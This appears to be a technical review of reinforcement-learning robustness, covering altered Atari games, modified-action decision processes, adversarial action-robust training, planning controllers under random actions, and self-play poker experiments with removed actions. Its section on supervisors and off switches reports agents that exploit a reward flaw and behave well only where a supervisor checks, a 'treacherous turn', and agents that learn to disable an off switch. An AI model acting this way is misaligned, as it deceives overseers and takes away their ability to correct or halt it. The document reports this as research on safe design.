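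| IMPALA | 17,421 | 1,656 | 11,778 | 1,772 |
| i-DQN | 11,251 | 1,573 | 600 | 63 |
| M-DQN | 15,340 | 1,155 | 722 | 91 |
| Humans | 2,407 | 13,223 | – | – |
| Random play | 1,534 | 520 | – | – |

The agents lost between 86% and 95% of their River Raid scores. Nobody trained an agent on the variant, so the third score needed to split the loss in the usual way is missing. However, ordinary people averaged 13,223 under the same restriction, so PPO's 933 is at least 12,000 points below what a player can achieve. The human average is uncertain, but even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, 8,391, is five times the best agent's score.

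Lost capability is harder to judge because the two versions may not award points in the same way. In ordinary River Raid, the player scores by destroying things. Blüml and colleagues write that the player can collect points in the variant by dodging enemies. If the scoring did change, the difference between scores in the two versions doesn't measure the value of free shooting. A scoring change would also help explain why people scored over five times as much with their guns restricted. It doesn't affect the comparison between agents and people within the variant.

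In James Bond, the agents lost between 78% and 98% of their scores when their gun fired straight up. A gun like that may just be a worse weapon, but there are no results for people or for agents trained with straight shots, so nobody knows how much of the score a well-prepared player would also lose.

### Following the wrong paddle

Pong is the clearest example of how a policy can score well and still be brittle. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Some of the same researchers had found in earlier work that agents learned to use the opponent's paddle to position their own.

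Watching such an agent play the ordinary game wouldn't reveal this. Importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, don't reveal it either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would also expect for an agent that tracks the ball.

The "lazy enemy" variant separates the two cues, the ball and the opponent's paddle. HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent by repeatedly writing the paddle's previous position back into memory. This should not affect a player who watches the ball. In the 2025 study, however, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 and DQN's from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, so the agents differ in how much they depend on the opponent's paddle.

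Agents trained from the start on the lazy-enemy variant scored 18.1 in the first study, so PPO can learn to play well without using the enemy's paddle as a cue. In ordinary Pong, agents don't need to learn this, because following the enemy's paddle wins nearly as many points as following the ball would. The lazy enemy doesn't remove any of the agent's actions, but a policy that relies on such cues could also do badly when an action stops working and the screen looks the same.

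### Agents that see objects

If agents rely on irrelevant details of the picture, giving them a list of objects instead might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several object-based agents. The best were SCoBots, which turn the screen into objects and relations between them and choose actions with decision trees. They lost about 20% of their performance across all the variants, and less than 30% on nine of the 15 variants that people also played.

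Object masks helped most when only appearances changed. Two PPO agents that saw masks of the objects instead of the full picture still scored 80 and 96 in Boxing after their boxer turned red. They also did well against the lazy Pong opponent, with scores of 12. But the masks didn't show them what to do when they couldn't shoot. With limited fire in River Raid, their scores fell from about 7,950 to 523 and 1,677, the first of which is close to the score of random play.

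### Comparison with human players

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and assigned each of them one game. Participants practised the ordinary version for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played a variant for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis includes 128, or eight or nine per game. (The main text gives 134 at one point, but the appendix explains that 128 remained after exclusions.)

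Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, whose variant adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, whose variant changes the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from the full image, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variants.

The design exaggerates the contrast between people and agents in at least three ways. The researchers chose variants on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do well, so the 15 variants are not a fair sample of possible changes. The people also played the variant last, after up to half an hour of practice on the original game. They could learn during their 15 minutes with the variant, whereas the agents' policies were frozen. A fairer test would let some people start with the variant and compare their first few attempts with the agents' scores.

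These problems matter less for the conclusion that the variants are playable. If someone scores 13,000 points with restricted guns, that score is possible, however they learned to reach it.

### Newer agents and follow-up studies

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) later repeated the general finding in *JAXtari*, for which they rebuilt more than 45 Atari games as editable programs. They did this because changing a game's memory mostly lets researchers only cancel parts of it, while editing the rebuilt games also lets them move ladders or turn bonuses into penalties. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games did worse on most of the modified versions, including simpler ones. The paper warns that some modifications change a game's difficulty or best policy, which makes a lower score ambiguous.

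Another follow-up found much smaller losses. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave agents each object's position relative to the player's character instead of its position on the screen. On HackAtari variants of ten games, a transformer network with relative positions lost 4% of its performance, compared with 30% for the same network with screen positions. For a simpler network, the losses were 7% and 62%.

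More surprisingly, an ordinary PPO agent that learned from the screen image also lost only 7%. The two studies used different sets of variants and measured losses differently, so this doesn't contradict the 2025 results outright. Blüml and colleagues compare scores with random play, while Derstroff and colleagues compare them with the lowest possible score. An agent that falls from 99 to −1 in Boxing, where the lowest score is −100, has lost everything by the first measure but only half by the second. The size of the "typical" drop therefore depends heavily on the choice of variants and measure.

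All four of these studies come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tested agents on altered versions of Breakout, but only the colours were changed. An independent test of agents that lose a capability would be more useful.

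### Do the failures show a lack of intelligence?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning agents are nowhere near human intelligence. A footnote to the title defines intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task that people handle with ease. The tested agents lack intelligence in that sense. Their high scores in the ordinary games didn't come from the understanding that lets a person keep playing when the traffic stops or the opponent stands still.

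Each agent had trained on only one version of one game, and its reward did not favour policies that would also work in other versions. The human participants hadn't seen the variants either, but they had a lifetime of experience with moving objects, broken tools and probably other video games. Some of the difference between people and agents therefore comes from what they had practised rather than how well they learn.

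Even if the objection is right, a policy that collapses when its boxer changes colour is brittle, and anyone who deploys it needs to know that. But the objection does weaken the claim about reinforcement learning agents in general. To test that claim, researchers would need to train agents on many variants of a game and then try them on new ones, including some that remove an action. Blüml and colleagues recommend testing on unseen variants, but their own agents had trained only on the original games.

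## Agents whose chosen action is replaced before it is carried out

In One-armed Boxing, the punch command remains available but sometimes has no effect. In a broader family of changes, the agent chooses one action and the environment carries out another. For example, a safety driver might grab the steering wheel of an automated car, or a gust of wind might push a drone sideways. Whether an agent learns to work around such replacements depends heavily on its learning algorithm, and agents using some common algorithms never do, however long they train.

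### Modified-action decision processes

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one component, a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the environment carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the extended model a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is simply π(a | s).

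The function P_A depends on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other situations before letting it act. Masking is a special case, because if P_A sets the probability of barred actions to zero and rescales the rest, it produces the same probabilities as a masked softmax.

Langlois and Everitt assume that the agent finds out after each step which action the environment carried out, and learns from that action instead of the one it picked. Much of what follows depends on this assumption.

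### Why some algorithms learn as if nothing were replaced

Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning, named after the sequence it learns from (state, action, reward, state, action). Langlois and Everitt compare Q-learning with two versions of it. Suppose the environment carries out action a in state s, the agent receives reward r, and the next state is s′. Each algorithm then moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

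| Algorithm | Target | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest Q-value |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | Drawn from the agent's policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The one the environment carries out next |

The two versions of Sarsa are the same unless actions are replaced, in which case only empirical Sarsa's target reflects what will actually happen in the next state.

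For example, suppose an agent has to cross a river. It can take a detour worth 6 points or step onto a bridge. On the bridge, walking ahead earns 10 points and stepping aside loses 10. On three crossings out of ten, the wind makes the agent step aside whatever it chose, so the bridge is really worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. Leaving out discounting and exploration, the algorithms learn the following:

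| Algorithm | Learned value of the bridge | Route | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Bridge | 4 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Bridge | 4 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 4 | Detour | 6 |

Q-learning correctly learns that walking ahead earns 10 and stepping aside loses 10, but it wrongly assumes that it will be able to walk ahead. The best possible score is 10 without wind and 6 with it, so the lost capability is 4 points, and the Q-learning agent has an adaptation shortfall of 2. More practice in the wind won't reduce this shortfall, so such an agent would be a poor choice for the "agent trained for the changed game" when splitting a fall in score into these two parts.

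If the agent instead records the action it chose, the wind becomes part of the environment's dynamics. Choosing to walk ahead then earns 4 points on average, and a Q-learning agent takes the detour.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal Q-values of the game without replacements. The proof requires that the environment keep carrying out every action in every state, and virtual Sarsa must also gradually stop exploring. A permanent mask breaks the first condition because the environment never carries out the barred action. That action's Q-value never changes from its initial value, and Q-learning may still include it when taking the maximum for its target unless the programmer excludes it.

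The problem with Empirical Sarsa is that it may have no stable policy to learn. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 earns 2 points and ends the game, action 2 loses 2 points and ends the game, and action 3 earns 1 point and lets the agent choose again. The environment replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy always picks action 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the policy always picks action 1, action 3 would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to it. Once the policy always picks action 3, that action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch back.

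### Policy gradients and evolution strategies

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, multiplies the gradient of log π(a | s) by the total reward that followed action a. On average this gives the direction that most improves the policy, but only if the agent sampled a from its policy. If the environment substitutes another action and the agent records the substitute, the update treats it as if it had been sampled from the policy. Recording the originally chosen action avoids this error when the replacement depends only on the state and that action.

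Evolution strategies learn from total reward rather than from individual actions. They test many slightly altered policies and move towards those that score highest, so they can adapt to any pattern of replacement, but they usually need much more experience than methods that learn from each action.

Langlois and Everitt tested all of these methods on a game with one decision and three levers, worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment pulls each lever with a probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), where π(a) is the policy's probability of picking that lever, so it more often pulls the levers that the policy seldom picks. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always picked the first lever. The environment then pulled it only 2% of the time and each of the others 49%, for an average of −0.46. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst lever and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its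 choices almost evenly between the first two levers and had the lowest average, −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a general account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. Recording the chosen lever would not have helped it here, because the environment responds to the policy's probabilities and not to the individual choice.

### Experiments with supervisors and off switches

In the main experiment, the agent first chooses whether to perform a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other place. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task as intended earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent is in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy on the simulated task. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor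 replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which loses the agent 3 points.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of an algorithm ended with the same policy. The average scores below follow from the rules:

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
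| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task as intended would average 1.8. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality tends to end in an abort, so it avoids doing so. It doesn't learn that its own behaviour in simulation triggers the abort, because it compares actions as if each one would be carried out. The evolution strategy learns to exploit this link by behaving well only where the supervisor is looking. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent holds back to gain a supervisor's trust. They argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be preferable, because its constant aborts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

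Two of the test environments are grid worlds adapted from earlier work by Leike and colleagues. In one, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct path to the goal. Moving onto it earns a small reward, but the environment then replaces 90% of the agent's later actions with random ones, which mostly lead away from the goal. In the other, a supervisor has a 50% chance of permanently halting the agent at a certain square, unless the agent has first pressed a button that disables the off switch.

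Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and left the off switch alone. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. These were the final policies in every run, although virtual Sarsa sometimes changed its strategy during training on the off-switch task. (The main text reports 15 runs of 100 million steps, the appendix 10 runs of 10 million.)

Leike and colleagues had suspected that the difference came from whether an algorithm learns about the policy it follows, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its own policy but still behaves like Q-learning.

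Most designers would want an agent that avoids the whisky and leaves the off switch alone, but none of the four algorithms did both. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer who can tell the two kinds of replacement apart could get Q-learning to do both by recording the chosen action when the agent is drunk and the executed action when the supervisor steps in.

### Training against an adversary

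Another approach is to train the agent against an opponent that interferes with it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) did this with simulated robots. The opponent, a second learner, applied forces to the robot and learned which ones did the most harm. The idea was that errors in a simulator act like unexpected forces, so a robot that can withstand the opponent should also cope when reality differs from the simulation.

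Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, moved the interference to the agent's own actions. They proposed two models, each with a parameter α between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's power:

- In the probabilistic model, the environment carries out the adversary's action with probability α and the agent's action otherwise.
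- In the noisy model, it always carries out a mixture, (1 − α) × the agent's action + α × the adversary's action.

If α is 0.1, the agent sets a motor to 1 and the adversary sets it to −1, then in the probabilistic model the motor runs at 1 90% of the time and at −1 otherwise. In the noisy model, it always runs at 0.8. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to sudden pushes and the noisy model to a constant force, such as extra weight.

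In both models, the agent looks for the policy π that does best against the worst adversary π̄:

max over π, min over π̄, of the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(t)

In the river example, an adversary in the probabilistic model would always choose to step aside on the bridge, so crossing is worth 10(1 − α) − 10α = 10 − 20α. The detour is better once α exceeds 0.2. An agent that trains with α at 0.1 still crosses the bridge and is no better prepared for strong wind than an ordinary agent. One that trains with α at 0.3 takes the detour even when there is no wind, and earns 6 points instead of 10. The right value of α therefore depends on how much interference the agent will meet.

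Tessler and colleagues proved that the probabilistic model always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. Only one side's action takes effect at each step, so the agent can pick its best action without guessing what the adversary will do. In the noisy model both actions take effect together, and the agent may need to randomise.

Tessler and colleagues' algorithm for the probabilistic model alternates between computing the agent's best policy against the current adversary and moving the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the most harmful response. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − η + γη, so the method converges if both steps are exact. Neural networks can only approximate these steps, and the researchers call the deep version a heuristic. This version builds on DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques, and in the probabilistic model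 it updates the agent ten times for each update of the adversary.

They tuned the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and then tested it on other robots with altered masses and random replacement actions. Both models outperformed ordinary DDPG in most tasks. But in InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, training in the probabilistic model made the agent perform worse. One of their explanations is that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task at all.

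The trained agents also tended to score higher when nothing interfered with them. This complicates the claim of robustness, because an agent that is better at walking will usually also walk better when pushed. Tessler and colleagues found that the adversary's interference could replace the random noise that DDPG normally uses to explore, so some of the benefit may come from better exploration.

### Recent results on action robustness

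*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave a more efficient algorithm for solving the probabilistic model. Its regret grows at the lowest rate that any algorithm can guarantee.

On the practical side, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, removed the need to train a second learner. In their model, the adversary adds a small disturbance δ, no larger than a limit ε, to each action. A second Q-function learns from the target

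r + γ min Q(s′, a′ + δ), over all permitted δ

so its estimates already assume the worst disturbance at every later step. The policy then improves a weighted combination of this cautious estimate and the ordinary one.

They compared their method with TD3, a refinement of DDPG, and with Tessler and colleagues' training. The table shows average scores without interference and under the strongest of their attacks, for which they trained a separate attacker against each policy:

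| Robot | TD3 | TD3, attacked | Tessler and colleagues | Tessler and colleagues, attacked | Nie and colleagues | Nie and colleagues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 719 | 705 | 56 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 740 | 2,616 | 1,070 | 4,725 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 621 | 2,865 | 806 | 3,618 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 2,941 | 1,461 | 676 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

The new method has the highest score for every robot, with or without interference, but it is much more robust to this attack only in Ant. In HalfCheetah, it gains 2,343 points without interference but only 287 under attack, which is less than the margin of error. The benefits are clearer against a weaker attack, which picks each disturbance using ordinary Q-values. Under that attack, the new method raises the score from 1,938 to 4,006 in Walker2d and from 1,110 to 2,554 in Hopper, far more than it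 gains without interference.

The attacker's skill matters more than the presence of disturbances. Random disturbances lowered TD3's score in Ant by 2%, while the strongest attack under the same size limit lowered it by 87%, or 4,829 points. If we treat "the strongest attack of this size" as the fixed opponent, at least 2,134 of those points are adaptation shortfall, because the new method scored 2,853 under such an attack. Nobody knows how much higher the best policy could score.

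Tessler and colleagues' method does far worse here than in their own study, even without attacks. Its score is closest to TD3's in Hopper, the task they had tuned it on, so the settings may not suit the other robots. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) also found that drones trained this way earned lower and more variable rewards as α rose from 0.1 to 0.4. If the adversary was still interfering when the rewards were measured, any policy would have shown some of that decline. A shared set of tests would help settle such disagreements, and *RobustRLlib* (2026) now offers a common library and benchmark for robust algorithms.

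### Video game controllers with unreliable actions

*Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents* (Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016) tested the replacement of chosen actions on programs that plan instead of learning a policy in advance. The General Video Game AI Competition gives each program, or controller, 40 milliseconds per move and a simulator for trying out actions. The study compared four competition winners with two simple sample controllers that the organisers give entrants. Each controller played 500 rounds of each of four games.

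The researchers then replaced a quarter of all actions with random ones. They did this in the game and the simulator together, in the game alone, and in the simulator alone. These are the average percentages of games won:

| Controller | Ordinary | Game and simulator | Game only | Simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YBCRIBER (winner) | 89.4 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| OLETS (winner) | 89.0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
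| OLMCTS (sample) | 82.5 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| Return42 (winner) | 81.6 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| RHGA (sample) | 78.1 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 57.0 |
| YOLOBOT (winner) | 72.7 | 53.7 | 49.8 | 64.1 |

The competition ranks controllers by awarding points for their place in each game. OLMCTS rose from joint fourth to first in all three noisy conditions, while OLETS fell from first to last when both the game and the simulator were noisy. The other sample controller, RHGA, never rose above fourth, so simplicity alone doesn't explain OLMCTS's rise. OLMCTS chooses moves by averaging over many simulated continuations, so it probably depends less on any one action working. But it came close to last in Butterflies, a game about catching randomly moving insects, whenever there was noise.

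OLMCTS's results also set an upper limit on the other controllers' unavoidable losses. With noise in both the game and the simulator, it won 74.8% of its games, so at least 25 of the 39 percentage points that OLETS lost were due to poor adaptation. When only the simulator was noisy, the game hadn't changed, so the controllers lost no capability. Return42 still won fewer than half as many games as before, only because it planned for action replacements that never happened.

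### Comparing replacement with removal

An adversary that can replace every action (α = 1 in the probabilistic model) can force any move in any state. It can reproduce the effect of any mask on a fixed policy, so its most harmful attack does at least as much damage as the most harmful mask. Under that attack every policy gets the same score, so the whole loss is lost capability. An adversary that removes actions has the same power if it can choose one action and remove all the others.

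When interference is more tightly limited, either removing or replacing actions can be more harmful. Suppose an agent has three actions worth 10, 6 and −10. If the best action is removed, a well-prepared agent loses 4 points. If its choice is instead replaced with the worst action with probability α, it loses 20α points on average, which is more than 4 when α exceeds 0.2. But if the agent's policy falls back on the worst action when the best is missing, removing the best action loses it 20 points, as much as replacing its choice every time. In Kuhn poker, Kujur found that a learned remover was about four times as damaging as a learned replacer. That ratio likewise reflects the limits and training of the two adversaries, since a replacer free to change every action could have forced the same moves.

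## Removing a player's actions during self-play training

When one player loses an action during self-play, the other can learn to take advantage. Kujur tested how much this matters by removing an action from one player halfway through training. In Kuhn poker, that player's average payoff fell almost to the worst possible level if it had no choices left, but barely changed if it could still decide whether to call a bet. Kujur attributes the difference to a threshold in how self-play agents learn. However, the values of the changed games account for almost all of it, and when the restricted player has no choices left, its policy can't have caused the drop.

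### Losing the bet in Kuhn poker

The agents used tabular Q-learning and took a random action 15% of the time to explore. One agent played both seats, with separate table entries for each (using two agents made no difference). Each of the 20 runs lasted 20,000 hands, and player one lost its action after 10,000.

Kujur's program uses the same action, "bet", for opening the betting and for calling. Removing it everywhere forces player one to check and then fold to any bet. In a milder condition, the program removed the action only at the first move, so player one had to check but could still call. Kujur also ran both tests with a fixed pair of equilibrium strategies, which don't react to the change. These are player one's average winnings in chips per hand:

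| Where player one loses "bet" | Learning agents, before | Learning agents, after | Fixed strategies, before | Fixed strategies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move only | −0.041 | −0.065 | −0.060 | −0.053 |
| Everywhere | −0.041 | −0.926 | −0.060 | −0.221 |

The timing of the full removal made no difference. Player one's average afterwards was −0.926 when the change came at hand 3,000, −0.927 at hand 10,000 and −0.925 at hand 17,000. In another test, the program restored the action after 5,000 hands, and the average returned to −0.025. A Q-table keeps its old values for a barred action, which probably helped the recovery. Kujur warns that deep networks may not recover as well.

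Two more tests, with five runs each, show what causes the collapse. A Q-learning agent that stopped learning when the change happened averaged −0.141, and the test against a fixed equilibrium opponent, mentioned earlier, gave −0.228. Kujur concludes that the cause is "co-adaptation", but player one makes the same moves in every version, so the differences must come from player two.

### Contingent action capacity

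Kujur's explanation uses a measure called contingent action capacity, which is the number of information sets at which a player still has at least two actions. A weighted version multiplies each of these by the probability that play reaches it, so a choice that never comes up counts for nothing. (The attacker study in the next section also takes into account how much each decision is worth.)

Kujur claims that self-play collapses when the weighted capacity is zero, and that a single remaining decision prevents this as long as play sometimes reaches it. For Kuhn poker, Kujur gives player one an unweighted capacity of 2 in the full game, 1 without the opening bet and 0 without any bets. These numbers count betting positions and ignore the cards. Player one has six information sets, as Kujur notes in the attacker study, so by the definition the capacities should be 6, 3 and 0. The single decision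 that prevented collapse was therefore three decisions, one for each card.

### What each version of the game is worth

Player one can put a chip in the pot in two ways, by opening with a bet or by calling one. Taking away either or both gives four versions of the game:

| Player one may open with a bet | Player one may call | Value for player one | Kujur's learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −1/18 (−0.056) | −0.034 |
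| No | Yes | −1/18 (−0.056) | −0.065 |
| Yes | No | −1/9 (−0.111) | Not tested |
| No | No | −1 | −0.926 |

The second value follows from the original solution of the game. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* gives a family of optimal strategies for player one, one of which never opens with a bet. It always checks, and if player two bets, it calls with the King, calls one time in three with the Queen and folds the Jack. This strategy is still available without the opening bet and still guarantees −1/18, so removing that action does not reduce the value player one can guarantee.

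If player one can open but can't call, player two should bet after every check, because player one has to fold. Every check then costs player one a chip. Its best strategy is to bet every King and Queen and a third of its Jacks. Player two calls with the King, folds the Jack and calls a third of the time with the Queen. Player one's average result with each card is:

- King: it wins 1 from a Jack and an average of 4/3 from a Queen, or 7/6 overall.
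- Queen: it wins 1 from a Jack and loses 2 to a King, or −1/2 overall.
- Jack: it averages −1 whether it checks or bluffs.

The average of the three is −1/9. Losing the call alone therefore lowers player one's expected result by only 1/18 of a chip per hand, and losing the opening bet alone doesn't lower it. Losing both lowers it by 17/18, because player two can then bet every hand and win every ante. Either action largely makes up for the loss of the other, so the large drop comes only when both are gone.

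### Predicting the collapse

Against any opponent, a player one who always checks and folds to a bet loses an average number of chips per hand equal to twice the share of hands in which player two bets with the lower card. If player two never bet, the higher card would always win and player one would break even. Betting with the higher card gains player two nothing, since it would have won the same ante anyway. Betting with the lower card makes player one fold the winning hand, so player two gains one chip instead of losing one.

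At equilibrium, player two bets with the lower card only when it bluffs with the Jack. It holds the Jack in a third of hands and bluffs with a third of those, so player one loses an average of 2 × 1/9 = 2/9 of a chip per hand. An opponent that always bets has the lower card half the time, so player one loses an average of 2 × 1/2 = 1 chip per hand. If that opponent instead takes a random action 15% of the time, it checks in half of those cases and bets in 92.5% of hands overall, so player one averages −0.925 chips per hand.

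This accounts for Kujur's results at every exploration rate:

| Player two | Predicted average for player one | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equilibrium strategy | −0.222 | −0.221 and −0.228 |
| Always bets, 30% random actions | −0.850 | −0.849 to −0.853 |
| Always bets, 15% random actions | −0.925 | −0.924 to −0.927 |
| Always bets, 5% random actions | −0.975 | −0.974 to −0.976 |
| Always bets, 1% random actions (DQN) | −0.995 | −0.994 |

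The same reasoning applies to Matching Pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who can show only tails loses every round to an opponent who has learned this. If the opponent acts randomly 15% of the time, it picks the wrong side 7.5% of the time, so the restricted player should average −0.925 + 0.075 = −0.85, and Kujur measured −0.851.

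The reported collapse thus reflects the value of the changed game, with losses slightly reduced by the opponent's random moves. Kujur tried to remedy it with bonuses for varied play, but the average remained between −0.923 and −0.927 because a player with only one legal move can't vary its play.

The milder change would be a better test of brittleness because it doesn't change the value of the game. Suppose player one has learned another of Kuhn's optimal strategies, in which it always opens with a bet when it holds the King. It has never learned how to respond when it checks a King and the opponent bets. If a mask forces it to check, and it then folds the King to half of the opponent's bets, it averages −0.139 against the equilibrium opponent instead of −0.056. The whole difference, 1/12 of a chip per hand, is adaptation shortfall. Kujur let the agents keep learning after the milder change,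 so they could correct such mistakes, and didn't report results for a frozen agent in that condition.

### Whether one remaining decision is enough

In Kuhn poker, it depends on the decision. Suppose player one must always check and may call with only one of the three cards, which gives it a capacity of exactly 1:

| The only card with which player one may call | Player two's best response | Value for player one |
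|---|---|---|
| King | Bets the King and Jack, checks the Queen | −1/6 |
| Queen | Always bets | −2/3 |
| Jack | Always bets | −1 |

With the Jack, player one has a real choice in a third of all hands. But calling with the lowest card always loses two chips instead of one, so the value remains −1. A single reachable decision therefore doesn't always prevent collapse. This is consistent with Kujur's formal result, in which the value improves only if optimal play at the remaining decision beats the forced move. The summary of the theory omits this condition and requires only one decision with positive reach.

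Leduc poker is a different kind of counterexample. A player who can't raise can still choose between folding and calling whenever the opponent raises, so the capacity is well above zero. Player one still averaged −0.252 after losing all raises, compared with an equilibrium value of −0.087 for the unrestricted game. *A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL*, a shorter version of the study with five runs, reports −0.31, compared with −0.10 when player one loses only the opening raise. Both conditions leave the player with many decisions, although the paper presents the difference as the same sharp threshold between no decisions and one. Without the equilibrium value of the game in which player one can't raise, it's impossible to tell how much of the loss was avoidable.

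Kujur treats Liar's Dice as a case that supports the threshold. Each player secretly rolls a die, and the players take turns making increasingly high claims about the two dice together, such as "two fives". A player can instead challenge the last claim, but loses if it was true. When Kujur removed all claims from one player, that player averaged −0.032 and did not collapse. Kujur's explanation is that the player could still choose when to challenge. But if challenging was the only action left, the player had no such choice, and an opponent could win every game by truthfully announcing its own die. Either some other action remained available, or the opponent failed to find this very simple winning strategy in 10,000 games.

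When the program instead made the player always take the lowest legal action, the player's average fell to −0.524. If the lowest legal action is the lowest possible claim, an opponent could win every time by forcing the player into a claim that the opponent's own die shows to be false. The value would then be −1, so the opponent would have learned only part of the exploit. Liar's Dice has 24,576 information sets, compared with 12 in Kuhn poker, so slower learning would be unsurprising.

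In games that aren't zero-sum, a player can be left with only one action without its results collapsing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Kujur removed cooperation from one player in a repeated version, and that player still averaged +1.12. The removed action was one the player would not have used at equilibrium, where it would already defect.

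In a cooperative game, two agents earned a point whenever both matched a random target, over ten rounds with three possible targets. Restricting one agent to a single action lowered the average score from 1.57 to 1.44. The agents had learned very little, since random choices would average 1.11 and a restricted agent with a good partner could average 3.33. The small drop is therefore weak evidence of how much the lost actions mattered.

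### Opponents that learn more slowly

Kujur repeated the full removal in Kuhn poker with other algorithms. Sarsa gave the same −0.927 as Q-learning, but PPO and REINFORCE gave −0.500. Neural fictitious self-play, which combines a learned best response with an average of past play, gave −0.505. Kujur says PPO and REINFORCE were partly protected because a softmax policy can't become completely deterministic after a finite number of updates.

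That can't explain player one's behavior, because player one no longer has a policy to preserve. Player two's softmax policy isn't limited to betting 50% of the time and can still bet 99%. If player two bet at random half the time, it would hold the lower card and bet in a quarter of all hands, so player one would average exactly −0.5. Judging from the averages, player two had most likely barely moved away from equal probabilities, perhaps because its learning rate of 0.01 was too low. But player one would also average −0.5 if player two bet three-quarters of its Jacks as bluffs and never bet the Queen, so checking player two's betting frequencies would settle the question.

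A similar problem affects the results for population training, in which player one faces a mixture of opponents instead of a single one. Kujur writes that player one's reward improved steadily as the population grew, but the reported average fell from −0.275 with three policies to −0.418 with five and −0.598 with fifteen. Player one always folded, so no population could have improved its play. The averages may have fallen because larger populations contained more policies that had learned to bet against a player who always folds.

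### How fast an opponent adapts

Kujur anticipates part of this criticism, conceding that when one player has no choices, the game becomes a simple search for the opponent's best response. Kujur says the study's contribution is the transition in learning, from collapse at zero capacity to stable play near the equilibrium once one decision remains.

Two competent learners should end up near the value of whatever game they are playing, and that value rises from −1 to −1/18 between the two conditions, so explaining the jump doesn't require a separate threshold in the learning process. The agents' scores were also closer to equilibrium than their strategies were. In Leduc poker, a best-responding opponent could win an average of 1.63 chips per hand from the agents before any action was removed, and 1.93 afterwards. Two equally weak players can still average close to the game's value because their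 mistakes cancel out.

One finding about opponents still holds. Without being told that the rules had changed, player two found nearly all of the available profit at three different points in training. Estimating the damage from a lost action by playing against opponents from before the change could therefore miss most of it.

The adaptation took no more than about 3,000 hands, since only that many remained after the latest change. Kujur reports an average of four hands, which seems too few for player two to learn the complete exploit. It has to learn that betting is profitable with each of its three cards, and more often than not it won't be dealt all three in four hands. The figure is probably the point when player one's results first dropped below some level.

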